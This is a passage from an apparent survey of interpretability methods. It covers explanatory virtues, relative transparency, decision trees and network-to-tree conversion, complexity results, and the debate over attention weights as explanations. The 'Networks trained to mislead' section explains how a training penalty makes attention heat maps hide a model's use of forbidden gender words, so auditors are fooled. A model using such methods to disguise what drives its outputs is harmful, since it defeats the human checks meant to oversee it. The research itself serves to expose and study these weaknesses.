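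Within these limits, Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that the best explanation depends on who receives it, because people start with different concepts and have different goals. Someone who needs to guarantee that a network is safe will want more precision than someone who only wants to steer it roughly. They quote Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that "there is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision."

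For choosing between valid explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, collect "explanatory virtues" from the philosophy of science, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. Three that they consider especially important are simplicity, success on new data, and being hard to vary. They define the last of these with the score

$$\mathrm{hv}(E) = \log P(\text{data} \mid E) - k(E)$$

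where the first term measures how well explanation $E$ fits the observations and $k(E)$ measures how complex it is. An explanation is hard to vary if every small change to it lowers the score. Suppose that an explanation of a circuit has a fit of −20 and a complexity of 50, so its score is −70. Adding a special exception for some awkward inputs improves the fit to −15 but raises the complexity to 62, and the score falls to −77. The exception was not worth making. If it had added only 2 to the complexity, the score would have risen to −67, and the original explanation would not have been hard to vary.

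This makes it harder to defend a bad explanation with excuses, but the judgment still depends partly on the reader, because one way to measure simplicity is by the length of the explanation given what people already know. The account of modular addition in terms of waves is short for someone who knows trigonometry, and much longer for someone who must learn it first. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say it is still an open question how to measure simplicity.

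Ayonrinde and Jaburi also use the virtues to assess existing methods. Circuits do well on accuracy and make testable predictions, but researchers usually study one circuit at a time and seldom explain several behaviours with the same parts. They are more hopeful about compact proofs, which turn an explanation into a mathematical guarantee about the network's performance. A better explanation gives a tighter guarantee from a shorter calculation. When they wrote, nobody knew how to get useful guarantees of this kind for much larger models.

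### Explanations for use and for a named reader

Two proposals from 2026 make the purpose and the reader part of the test. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose judging interpretability by what it enables people to do. Under their definition, a finding must inform a decision that people would not otherwise have made and that serves some aim outside interpretability. They also ask how precisely researchers have described the action and how well they have tested it.

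The relevant action depends on the audience. A developer may remove harmful training examples, a doctor may decide when to override a diagnosis, and a regulator may enforce a rule. Orgad and colleagues insist on comparing interpretability methods with ordinary alternatives. If the aim is to make a language model refuse dangerous requests, a method that edits its activations should do better than changing the prompt or training the model a little more. On an existing benchmark, though, prompting and further training often beat interpretability methods at steering language models.

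Usefulness is still different from transparency, as gradients and Jacovi and Goldberg's random highlighting both show. Orgad and colleagues partly allow for this by asking whether explanations of mechanisms correctly predict the results of interventions. They also note that an explanation can be accurate without being usable, and they do not expect all research to have immediate uses. As a test of the label, actionability can show that an explanation is worth having for some purpose, but only after other tests have shown that the explanation is true.

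Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, start with the reader instead. They define interpretability for a specified "target entity", which might be an expert, a group of people or another AI. They work out the theory for a reader who has a fixed vocabulary of concepts and a limited capacity for reasoning, and they lay down three requirements:

- The model must use each concept as the reader does. If enlarging an apple in a picture raises the reader's score for "size", it must also raise the model's.
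- The concepts must determine the output. If a model classifies something as an apple because it is small and round, changing the background should make no difference.
- The model must combine the concepts in ways that the reader can handle, which rules out a rule with a thousand conditions.

Barbiero and colleagues derive mathematical constraints from these requirements, which designers can build into a model or use to measure how far an existing one falls short. A strict reading of the second requirement would exclude Steerling-8B, because its scores also depend on a remainder that no concept accounts for. The language models they built on their principles perform as well as equivalent opaque models, and they conclude that the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability comes from how people design models.

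Stating the requirements first makes the claim much easier to check, but the specified reader may not resemble any real person. A concept can pass every test and still be one that doctors never use. Finding the limits of a person's reasoning also takes experiments, like the studies of human readers.

### Can a relative label excuse anything?

The main objection to the relative view is the one Kitcher and Salmon made to van Fraassen. If a network only has to be transparent to someone for some purpose, a company could call almost any network transparent. It could publish an unreadable file of weights and say the network is transparent to the company's engineers, or publish a reassuring story and say the network is transparent to its customers, who are satisfied. Greif observes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that people's interests in a model differ and that there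 is often no universal standard for which elements are relevant. Someone who wanted to avoid scrutiny could exploit this.

Defenders of relative transparency can reply that a relative claim can still be tested. Whether a building is accessible depends on who wants to enter it, but an inspector can measure whether a wheelchair fits through the door. Woodward and Ross (2021), in *Notes to Scientific Explanation*, suggest calling a theory of explanation thoroughly pragmatic only if context would still matter after people had made it explicit. Defenders of relative transparency do not need a theory that strong. Once they have named the reader and the purpose, whether the network is transparent to that reader for that purpose is an ordinary factual question.

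Suppose a bank claims that its explanation of a network lets refused applicants work out what would get them a loan. Before testing this, the bank specifies the applicants, the changes they may propose, such as a higher income or smaller debts, and the result that would count as success. It might predict that 80 out of 100 applicants given the explanation will propose a change that turns a refusal into an approval, and that far fewer will do so without it. The bank then runs the network on the altered applications. If 55 applicants succeed with the explanation and 50 without it, the claim is false, even if the applicants found the explanation clear.

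Specifying a reader and a purpose does not make a false explanation true. If a network's output does not depend on an applicant's postcode, an explanation that cites the postcode is wrong for the applicant, the engineer and the regulator alike. Van Fraassen's theory therefore needs to be supplemented with Woodward's, which tests an explanation by asking whether changing the cited factor would change the outcome. Researchers can change the postcode and run the network again, whereas nobody can move the stars to see whether Kennedy would have died on a different day. The purpose determines only which true explanation someone needs and how precise it should be.

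A company could still choose an audience that is easy to satisfy, for example by showing convincingly that its engineers can debug the network when the public wanted to know whether applicants can challenge a refusal. Experiments on the network cannot settle whose questions the company ought to answer, because that depends on people's rights and interests. But an applicant who reads "transparent to our engineers, for finding faults" can at least see that the company is not claiming the network is transparent to applicants.

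## Whether structure or size makes a model readable: the case of decision trees

People who agree on a reader and a purpose can still disagree about which property of a model makes it transparent to that reader. The standards of derived design and readable parts depend mostly on how designers built the model, so a large model can meet them as well as a small one. If a person must be able to work through the model, size matters too. Decision trees are a good test case because people often call them transparent without mentioning their size.

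A decision tree reaches its output through a series of tests. A bank's tree might first test whether an applicant earns more than $30,000 a year. If not, the output is a refusal. If so, the tree tests whether the applicant has missed a payment in the past year, and the result determines the output. The tests and final outputs are called nodes, and the final outputs are also called leaves. The tests that one applicant goes through form a path. The usual training procedure tries every feature and threshold, keeps the test that leaves the smallest error, and repeats this within each of the two resulting groups. It then prunes branches that add too little accuracy.

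### An A+ for interpretability

Much of the reputation of trees goes back to the statistician Leo Breiman (2001), who wrote in *Statistical Modeling* that trees "rate an A+" on interpretability. Breiman had used trees since the 1970s, including in a project for the US Environmental Protection Agency to predict whether a compound contained chlorine. The predictions were based on the compound's mass spectrum, a record of the weights of its fragments. Breiman turned what chemists knew about the signs of chlorine into 1,500 yes-or-no questions, and a tree built from them was right 95% of the time, both for compounds with chlorine and for those without. The tests in this tree meant something to a chemist because Breiman had based them on chemists' knowledge.

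Breiman considered trees good but not great predictors, and gave random forests an A+ for prediction. A random forest combines the outputs of many trees, and following a hundred trees at once is much harder than following one. So even in Breiman's own examples, a model made entirely of trees was not necessarily readable.

Lipton argued in 2016 that neither decision trees nor linear models are interpretable by nature. A deep tree, or a linear model with very many features, may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Even a small linear model can mislead. Vaccination may seem to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. A linear model also often needs heavily engineered features to match the accuracy of a deep network, which can work on features that people recognise.

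### Two ways to grasp a model

Räz (2022), in *ML Interpretability*, examines why people find linear models and decision trees readable, and concludes that the reasons differ between the two. Räz focuses on what a model outputs for every possible input rather than how it calculates the output.

In a linear model, a change in one feature always has the same effect. The apartment formula adds the same amount for another bathroom however large the apartment is. Someone who knows how a linear model responds at one point therefore knows how it responds everywhere, and can consider each feature separately. Neither is possible with a tree. Its output can jump, and its behaviour for one group of inputs can't be inferred from its behaviour for another. A person has to start from the top and see how the tests divide all possible inputs into regions, and then which output each region gets. The only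 functions that both kinds of model can represent are constants, which give the same output for every input. Räz concludes that no simple mathematical property explains why both are readable.

For trees, this kind of readability depends on size. Without a limit, training can keep splitting the data until the tree fits every example perfectly, so Räz calls only small trees interpretable. A small tree can be readable even when the data have thousands of features, because it uses only a few of them.

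Räz lists four things that make a model harder to interpret: more inputs, a larger model, more complicated responses to single features, and more complicated interactions between features. Deep networks usually have all four. But the four do not add up to a single score. A fairly small tree may combine many features, which would normally make it harder to interpret, and still be readable because it combines them through a series of simple tests. Structure does help here, as the small tree's better results in Slack and colleagues' experiment also suggest.

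### Tests that make no difference

People usually explain a decision tree's output by reading off the tests on the path that led to it. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020) show in *On Explaining Decision Trees* that a path can include tests that make no difference to the outcome.

Their simplest example is a tree that outputs 1 if $x_1$ or $x_2$ is 1, and 0 otherwise. The tree tests $x_1$ first. If $x_1$ is 1, it outputs 1; otherwise it tests $x_2$. For the input (0, 1), the path is therefore "$x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$". But $x_2 = 1$ alone guarantees the output, so someone who read the path as the reason for the output might wrongly think that $x_1 = 0$ mattered.

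The number of unnecessary tests can grow without limit. Suppose that the features come in pairs and the output is 1 if both members of any pair are 1:

$$(x_1 \text{ and } x_2) \text{ or } (x_3 \text{ and } x_4) \text{ or } \dots \text{ or } (x_{n-1} \text{ and } x_n)$$

With four features and the input (1, 0, 1, 1), the path in a standard tree includes all four tests, although $x_3 = 1$ and $x_4 = 1$ are enough to determine the output. With a hundred features, a path can include a hundred tests when two would be enough. Better pruning would not help, because removing any node from the four-feature tree would make some of its outputs wrong.

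The problem also occurs outside artificial functions. Izza and colleagues trained trees on public datasets with two widely used tools, and for a significant number of the datasets, most of the paths contained unnecessary tests. In some trees, such paths covered up to 98% of all possible inputs. One of the tools, from a company called Interpretable AI, produced a tree for the textbook problem of deciding whether to play tennis. The tree had a path for days with high humidity and an overcast sky, although an overcast sky was enough to determine the output.

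In a longer study, *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022), the same researchers examined trees published by others and found unnecessary tests in the example trees of most textbooks and in many research papers and surveys. Even trees that algorithms had proved to be the best possible compromise between accuracy and size contained them. The researchers also proved that only a very restricted class of functions has trees without any unnecessary tests. They warn that these tests may distract a doctor from the symptoms that determine the diagnosis.

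Reordering the tests often just moves the redundancy to another path. Testing $x_2$ before $x_1$ shortens the path for (0, 1) but adds an unnecessary test to the path for (1, 0). The two trees give the same output for every input, so their paths differ only because the tests are in a different order. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2025) cites evidence that equivalent trees like these can make up a fairly large share of the nearly optimal trees for a problem.

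A good defense of trees, which Izza and colleagues themselves supply, is that a computer can quickly remove the unnecessary tests. It takes one test on the path at a time and lets that feature have any value. If the remaining tests still rule out every path to a different output, the computer removes the test. In the four-feature example, every path to the output 0 includes either $x_3 = 0$ or $x_4 = 0$. An input with both features equal to 1 cannot follow any of these paths, so the tests of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are unnecessary. Izza and colleagues found that this takes negligible time in practice.

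The original path is still a correct record of what the tree did. On the input (0, 1), the tree tested $x_1$ and found a 0, and it would have stopped there if $x_1$ had been 1. A person who wants to check the tree's steps therefore needs the full path. But that path is misleading as a list of the facts the output depended on, so a patient who asks which symptoms led to a diagnosis needs the shortened one.

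### Turning a network into a tree

If a decision tree's structure makes it transparent, many neural networks can be given that structure too. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm, RENTT, that converts a neural network into a decision tree. The tree gives exactly the same outputs as the network if the network's activation functions are piecewise linear, as ReLU is.

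A ReLU network can be rewritten as a decision tree because each unit is either on, passing its sum through unchanged, or off, outputting zero. Once we know which units are on, the remaining calculation is only multiplication and addition, so the network reduces to a linear formula. The tree's tests determine which units are on, one at a time, and each leaf contains the resulting formula.

Take the unit with weights 0.5 and −1 and constant 0.3, and call its inputs $a$ and $b$. Suppose that its output goes to a second unit, which doubles it, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU. The equivalent tree has two tests:

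1. Is $0.5a - b + 0.3$ greater than 0? If not, the first unit is off and the network's output is 0.
2. If so, is $a - 2b - 0.4$ greater than 0? If not, the output is 0. If so, the output is $a - 2b - 0.4$.

For the inputs 4 and 1, both answers are yes, and the formula gives 1.6. The network gives the same result, because the first unit outputs 1.3, and 2 × 1.3 − 1 = 1.6.

Each additional hidden unit can double the number of branches, so a network with 12 hidden units could need 4,096 leaves, and one with 96 could need about $8 \times 10^{28}$. Monke and colleagues therefore build only the branches that their data reach. The table gives the size of some of these trees.

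| What the network predicts | Input features | Hidden units | Nodes in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| The absolute value of a number | 1 | 8 and 4 | 39 |
| The result of a linear formula | 3 | 8 and 4 | 48 |
| The quality of a wine | 13 | 8 and 4 | 68 |
| House prices in California | 8 | 8 and 4 | 159 |
| Whether a car is acceptable | 6 | 8 and 4 | 398 |
| The type of forest on a patch of land | 54 | 64 and 32 | 7,638,684 |

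Each tree was exactly as accurate as its network. If being a tree were enough to make a model transparent, every ReLU network would be transparent, since each has an equivalent tree, even if that tree is too large to store. Hardly anyone would call the last tree in the table transparent. It has about 13 nodes for every patch of land in the data, whereas the network it came from has fewer than 6,000 weights and constants. To classify a single patch, a person would have to go through 96 tests, each involving a weighted sum of up to 54 features. Monke and colleagues describe their trees as too complex to understand directly, and use them to calculate how much each feature contributes to an output.

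Converting a network to a decision tree does help when the network is simple enough. The formulas in the absolute-value tree have a weight of −1 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. Anyone who notices this can replace all 39 nodes with a single test of whether the input is negative. That simplification would have been hard to see from the network's weights. Changing a model's form can therefore make it readable, if the result is small.

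The trees are also incomplete, despite being called "exact". Monke and colleagues leave out branches that their data do not use, so a new input may need a missing branch, and adding it requires the original network. The full tree would cover every input, but for the forest network it would be too large to build.

### Do single-feature tests rescue the tree?

Someone who believes that structure is what matters can object that trees converted from networks are not the trees Breiman had in mind. A node in an ordinary tree tests one feature, such as income, and a person can say what the test means, whereas a node in a converted network tests a sum such as $0.5a - b + 0.3$, which may have no meaning anyone can state. This objection is fair, and it amounts to requiring that the parts of a tree be readable as well as its overall form.

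But requiring single-feature tests can make a tree much larger. Suppose that $a$ and $b$ are digits from 0 to 9 and the output is whether $a$ is greater than $b$. If a node can test a weighted sum, it only needs to test whether $a - b$ is greater than 0. A tree that compares one digit at a time with a fixed threshold needs at least 19 leaves. It could test whether $b$ is 9, then whether $a$ is 9, then whether $b$ is 8, and so on downwards. For whole numbers from 0 to 99, it needs at least 199 leaves. Each test is clear, but a person could read the whole tree and easily miss that it only checks whether $a$ is greater than $b$.

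### Questions that are easier to answer for trees

A better argument for structure comes from computational complexity, the theory of how the time needed to solve a problem grows with its size. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) propose comparing kinds of model by how hard it is to compute answers to questions about their outputs. They call one kind more interpretable than another, for a given question, if the question falls in an easier class of problems for the first kind.

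They illustrate the questions with an imaginary journal that uses a model to reject papers automatically. A rejected author might ask for the smallest change that would have got the paper accepted. Or the editor might explain that the model rejects any paper with more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points, whatever else it contains. A set of facts that guarantees the decision in this way is called a sufficient reason.

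Barceló and colleagues compare free binary decision diagrams (a generalisation of decision trees), linear models with a cut-off, and ReLU networks, all with only yes-or-no features. In the table, "easy" means that a computer can always answer in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. "Hard" means that no known method does this for every model, and most experts believe that none exists.

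| Question | Tree-like diagrams | Linear models | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that would alter the output? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Do these features guarantee the output? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| What is the smallest set of features that guarantees it? | Hard | Easy | Harder still |
| How many inputs with these features get a yes? | Easy | Hard | Hard |

Trees do well on the second question because a computer can check the editor's statement by looking at every path that ends in acceptance and making sure that each contains a test that a long paper in small type would fail. A network has no such list of paths, so the computer may have to try every combination of the other features. If 50 of them can vary, there are about a thousand trillion combinations. Clever methods can often avoid trying them all, but no known method always can.

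The third question is hard even for the tree-like diagrams. This is consistent with Izza and colleagues, who look for an explanation from which nothing can be removed, which need not be the smallest one. Suppose the output is 1 exactly when $x_1 = 1$ or both $x_2$ and $x_3$ are 1, and the input has all three equal to 1. Then "$x_2 = 1$ and $x_3 = 1$" is sufficient and neither test can be removed, but "$x_1 = 1$" is shorter. Removing unnecessary tests is quick, but finding the shortest explanation may not be.

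These results favour structure because Barceló and colleagues measure the difficulty of each question against the model's own size. A tree and a network of the same size in memory can differ greatly in how hard it is to find out what would change their outputs. Depth also seems to matter, since Barceló and colleagues prove that some questions are harder for deeper networks than for shallow ones. Trees and linear models each do better on one of the questions, so the results do not rank trees above linear models.

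They are also consistent with the enormous forest tree. If a computer could quickly convert any ReLU network into a single-feature tree of similar size, it could answer the hard questions about the network by asking them of the tree, where they are easy. So if those questions really are hard for networks, some networks must become much larger when converted or take a very long time to convert. The easy answers don't carry over to RENTT's trees, whose nodes test sums. Finding out whether any yes-or-no input can reach a given leaf may mean satisfying dozens of inequalities at once, which is a hard problem in general.

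Complexity theory describes how difficulty grows with the size of the problem, so we can infer little from it about any particular small model. A network with ten yes-or-no features has only 1,024 possible inputs, and a computer can answer all four questions by trying every one. The theory also measures difficulty for computers rather than people. A computer could quickly search a tree with seven million single-feature tests to find what a rejected author should change, although no person could read the tree. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their definition of interpretability is the right one.

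## Whether a visible quantity shows what drives the output: the case of attention weights

The path through a decision tree correctly records the calculation, but it can include tests that made no difference to the output. Attention weights can mislead people in a similar way. They are part of every transformer's calculation, are easy to display, and look like a measure of how much each word mattered. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have shaded the words of a text by their attention weights and offered the resulting heat map as an explanation.

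### A weighted average

Besides the attention weights, an attention step computes a list of numbers for each token, called its value, and outputs the weighted average of the values. In a classifier with a single attention step, a final layer multiplies this average by some trained weights $W$:

$$\text{output} = W \sum_t \alpha_t v_t = \sum_t \alpha_t \,(W v_t)$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is the attention weight of token $t$ and $v_t$ is its value. A heat map displays $\alpha_t$ and leaves out the rest.

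Suppose that each value is a single number and $W$ is 1. If two tokens both have the value 2, the output is 2 whether their attention weights are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.1 and 0.9. If the values are 0.1 and 5 instead, the token with weight 0.9 contributes 0.09 and the token with weight 0.1 contributes 0.5, so the paler word on the heat map contributes more than five times as much as the darker one. A token with a negative value lowers the output, but its attention weight doesn't show this because attention weights are never negative.

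The appeal of attention weights is easy to understand. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out that they form an explicit map from token to token, which resembles the way people read, whereas the internal states of earlier language networks were opaque. In 2016, Li and colleagues described attention as "an important way to explain the workings of neural models".

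### Attention is not explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, quoted that sentence as the common view and tested it. They reasoned that if attention weights explain predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

The main networks were BiLSTMs, which read a text word by word in both directions and produce a vector for each word. An attention step then averages the vectors. The tasks included judging film reviews, telling hockey posts from baseball posts, finding diabetes in hospital discharge summaries, and answering questions about news articles.

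Jain and Wallace compared rankings of the words in a text using Kendall's tau, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 0.4 means that the rankings agree on 70% of pairs and disagree on 30%. Depending on the task, the average tau ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 between attention weights and gradients, and from 0.05 to 0.44 between attention weights and the effect of deleting each word. Gradients and deletion usually agreed better with each other than either did with attention.

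Jain and Wallace acknowledged that neither measure is a perfect standard. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* makes the same point about all tests of faithfulness, since they use proxies for something nobody can observe directly, and different proxies can lead to different conclusions.

The second experiment changed the attention weights in trained networks. For a negative film review, the original weights emphasised the word "waste". Jain and Wallace found other weights that emphasised "was", and the network still gave the review a score of 0.01, which is strongly negative. They searched systematically for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output by at most 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. In every task, they found very different weights for many texts. The main exception was the discharge summaries of patients who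 did have diabetes. A few words seem to determine the prediction in those cases, and moving attention away from them changed it.

Jain and Wallace suspected that the BiLSTM was responsible, because it mixes information between words before the attention step. The vector at "was" may therefore reflect the whole review when the network averages the vectors. It then hardly matters which vector gets the weight, much as with two tokens that have the same value. When they used a simpler network that processes each word separately, tau rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. So part of the problem is that a heat map colours a word, but the weight belongs to a vector that may contain information from many words.

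### Removing the most heavily weighted parts

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, written independently at about the same time, Serrano and Smith (2019) gave attention an easier test. They ignored the mixing and asked only whether the weights show which vectors matter to later layers. They set a weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one again, and ran the rest of the network. The networks sorted questions by topic and predicted review ratings.

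Removing the vector with the highest weight nearly always changed the output probabilities more than removing a random one, and the exceptions were mostly near-ties. Attention weights therefore carry some information about importance. But in networks that typically assigned weights to ten or fewer sentences, removing the most heavily weighted sentence left the decision unchanged in more than 80% of cases on every dataset. Serrano and Smith suggest that this is partly because texts repeat themselves. A question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any of which would be enough to produce the same decision.

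Serrano and Smith then removed vectors one after another, starting with the highest attention weight, until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. Ranking by gradient often needed fewer than ranking by attention. In ten of the 16 networks that mixed information between words, it did so for more than half of the texts. They concluded that attention predicts importance only noisily.

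### Attention is not not explanation

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied within months in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They found the comparison with gradients convincing but objected to the altered weights. A trained network computes its attention weights with parameters it learned together with all its others. Jain and Wallace had instead chosen new weights separately for each text, independently of those parameters, so they had not shown that any actual network would produce them. It is also unsurprising that many sets of weights lead to the same answer when a network reduces 179 tokens, the average review length in one film dataset, to a single number. Attention might provide an explanation even if others exist.

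Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests and ran them on six of the original classification tasks. They scored networks by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises as a network finds more of the positive cases and raises fewer false alarms.

"Attention is not not Explanation" first tests the models with all attention weights made equal. F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 for identifying diabetes from medical records, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 for telling business news from world news. There is little reason to expect attention weights to explain a network's predictions when the network hardly needs attention, so the paper drops the news-article and newsgroup tasks.

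Next they trained the same network eight times from different random starting points to see how much the attention weights vary by chance. The weights were surprisingly stable on brief film reviews but varied a great deal for patients without diabetes, so the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for those patients are less remarkable.

For the other two tests, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained an adversary and a simple network. The adversary is a complete network trained to imitate the original's predictions while making its attention weights as different from the original's as possible. The simple network processes each word separately and averages the results using weights taken from elsewhere. If the original's weights contain useful information about the words, using them should improve the simple network's predictions.

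| Attention weights used by the simple network | Diabetes | Type of anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network did better with the original model's weights than with weights it learned itself, and on three of the four tasks it did much worse with the adversary's weights. But on all four tasks, some adversaries reached about the same F1 as the original with substantially different attention, although their weights were less extreme than those of Jain and Wallace.

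Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention weights explain an output depends on the kind of explanation people want, plausible or faithful, and that anyone looking to attention for the one faithful explanation should be cautious. Their results are good evidence that the weights are not arbitrary, but weaker evidence that they are faithful. The simple network's success shows that the weights contain information about which words are useful for the task, much as a successful probe shows that activations contain information. Neither result shows that the original network's output depended on that information in the way a reader would suppose.

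### Networks trained to mislead

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, made the problem practical. Other researchers had used attention weights to check whether networks that guess people's occupations relied on words such as "she". Pruthi and colleagues, who include Lipton, showed how a developer could defeat such a check. They chose a set of forbidden words and added a penalty to the training criterion,

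$$-\lambda \log(1 - a)$$

where $a$ is the share of attention on the forbidden words and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda = 1$, a share of 0.5 costs 0.69 and a share of 0.01 costs only 0.01.

The table gives results for their simplest network, which applies attention directly to the vectors of individual words. In the first two tasks, the forbidden words are those that indicate gender. In the third, each text combines a film review with an unrelated sentence, and the forbidden words are those in the review. The figures in brackets are the share of attention on the forbidden words.

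| Task | Accuracy without the forbidden words | Ordinary training | Training with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or other physician | 93.8% | 96.3% (51.4%) | 96.2% (1.3%) |
| Gender of a biography's subject | 66.8% | 100% (99.2%) | 99.2% (0.8%) |
| Positive or negative review | 48.9% | 70.7% (48.4%) | 48.4% (8.7%) |

In the gender task, the penalised network must still have been using the forbidden words, because it could not have come close to 99% accuracy without them. Yet it gave them less than 1% of its attention. The weighted average makes this easy, since a word whose weight falls from 0.5 to 0.01 contributes as much as before if its value becomes 50 times larger. Pruthi and colleagues found that networks did enlarge the vectors of forbidden words when they could not move the information elsewhere. BiLSTMs could also pass the information to neighbouring words. These methods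 do not always work, and on the reviews the simple network's accuracy fell to chance.

In one experiment, the altered heat maps convinced people that a gender-biased network did not use gender. Checking each attention head separately may not help an auditor, because a developer can penalise the largest share of attention in any head instead of the average across heads. Part of the objection to Jain and Wallace does not apply to these networks, because they compute the misleading weights themselves. An ordinary developer has no reason to add such a penalty, but someone who sees only the heat map cannot tell whether a developer has added one.

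### What the formula leaves out

The early dispute relied mostly on experiments. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, instead calculated what different explanations would be for a transformer with one layer and several attention heads. One of these was LIME, which obtains its weighted sum for a text by deleting random words. For a long text of distinct words and a single head, the number that LIME assigns to word $t$ is approximately

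$$\tfrac{3}{2}\,W\left(\alpha_t v_t - \alpha'_t v'_t\right)$$

where $\alpha'_t$ and $v'_t$ are the attention weight and value of the placeholder that replaces a deleted word. LIME thus compares the word's contribution with that of a blank. If the final layer cancels a word's value, so that $W v_t$ is zero, the word contributes nothing however much attention it gets. The gradient also contains the attention weight, which helps to explain why the two are correlated, but it includes the value and the final layer as well.

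In one example, a network judged the sentiment of a text containing "popular" and "questionable". The attention weights ranked "popular" as the most important word, while every other method ranked a different word first. All the methods marked "questionable" as important, but only LIME and one gradient method showed that it counted against a positive rating. When a network has several attention heads, people must also choose whether to average the weights or take the largest, and these choices can produce very different heat maps.

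Lopardo and colleagues conclude that the post-hoc methods capture more useful information than attention weights alone. This counts against the idea that a quantity from inside the model always explains the output better than one calculated afterwards. LIME is only an approximation, but in this network it reflects the whole calculation, whereas an attention weight is only one factor in a product. The mathematical analysis covers a single layer without nonlinear feed-forward steps, so it doesn't show how large the difference is in a modern language model.

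### From weights to the roles of heads

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, studied small language models with up to about 3 billion parameters. Inserting commas at clause boundaries made the models' predictions hold up better 40 to 80 tokens later. They then directly raised the attention scores of punctuation, articles and prepositions. Average attention to nearby tokens of these kinds rose by 16% to 24%, but two models did no better, a third may have done slightly worse, and the effects on a fourth roughly cancelled out. Dangal and Shakya conclude that these tokens help through the information in their vectors, not through the amount of attention they get. The result is weakened because they did not check that attention had also risen at the longer distances where they looked for benefits.

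Transformers also tend to give a large share of their attention to the first few tokens of a text, known as attention sinks, whatever they are. Someone who read an attention heat map as a measure of importance would conclude that the first word of almost every text was crucial.

Many researchers now study an attention head's output instead of its attention weights, and assign the head a role, such as selecting an arithmetic operation. The usual evidence is that removing the head damages the behaviour, that a probe can read the relevant information from its activation, and that restoring the activation repairs the damage. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) examines whether a head that passes all three tests also carries its supposed operation into another prompt.

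In Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, removing five attention heads typically cut the probability of the right answer when adding and subtracting clock times to about 15% of its former level. On other kinds of question, the largest cut was to about 62%. Restoring the most important head's activations during the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. This looks like strong evidence that the head helps to select the operation, but its activation evidently carried something broader about the prompt than "add". When Quirke copied the activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, the answer to the addition became about 3.4 times as likely. In a control where both prompts asked for the same operation, the answer to the source prompt still became about 3.8 times as likely.

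The full test covered roughly eight of the 15 combinations of three models and five kinds of computation, and none of the heads tested transferred an operation cleanly. As a check, Quirke inserted a vector already known to represent a task. Success rose from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but the vector had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for a different task, which is closer to the situation in the main experiments. The test may therefore have missed a transferable representation of an operation, and Quirke does not claim that these models have none. The results do show that a head can be needed for subtracting times without storing the instruction to subtract.

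### Grades for attention

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) grades four families of methods on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Only attention fails all three. Concept bottlenecks pass on falsifiability, and probes pass on reproducibility. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a large set of candidate concepts, fail on reproducibility and get "maybe" on the other two. These grades are judgements in a position paper, not experimental results. They draw on an earlier criticism that heat maps help researchers form intuitions without committing them to a falsifiable claim.

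The grade for falsifiability seems too harsh if it applies to every claim about attention. The 2019 experiments tested specific claims, such as that removing the most heavily weighted sentence will change the decision, and often found them false. A heat map can't be refuted, though, unless it comes with a prediction of what should happen if the highlighted words change.

Applied papers still present attention as an explanation. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues, 2025) presents a network that reads the facts of a legal case and predicts which laws are relevant. For each law, the network displays up to three sentences with the highest attention weights. Pawar and colleagues knew about the dispute and tested their explanations, so their paper is more informative than one that only shows a heat map.

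| Test of the displayed sentences | Indian criminal cases | European human rights cases |
|---|---|---|
| Removing them changed the prediction | 43.0% | 12.2% |
| They were enough to give the same prediction on their own | 70.9% | 90.2% |

For the European cases, a lawyer can reasonably treat the sentences as sufficient grounds for the network's prediction, but not as necessary ones, since the prediction usually stayed the same without them. Pawar and colleagues suggest that this is because long case descriptions repeat information. The figures would be easier to judge alongside the same figures for randomly chosen sentences.

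*Progressive Localisation in Localist LLMs* (2025) cites the critics of attention but argues that their objections don't apply to its own method, because a penalty during training shapes the attention patterns directly and these patterns are part of the mechanism. It concludes that there is "no gap between explanation and mechanism". But Pruthi and colleagues also shaped attention with a penalty during training, and although their weights were equally part of the mechanism, there was still a gap between the weights and what people took them to mean.

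### When a weight can be read as importance

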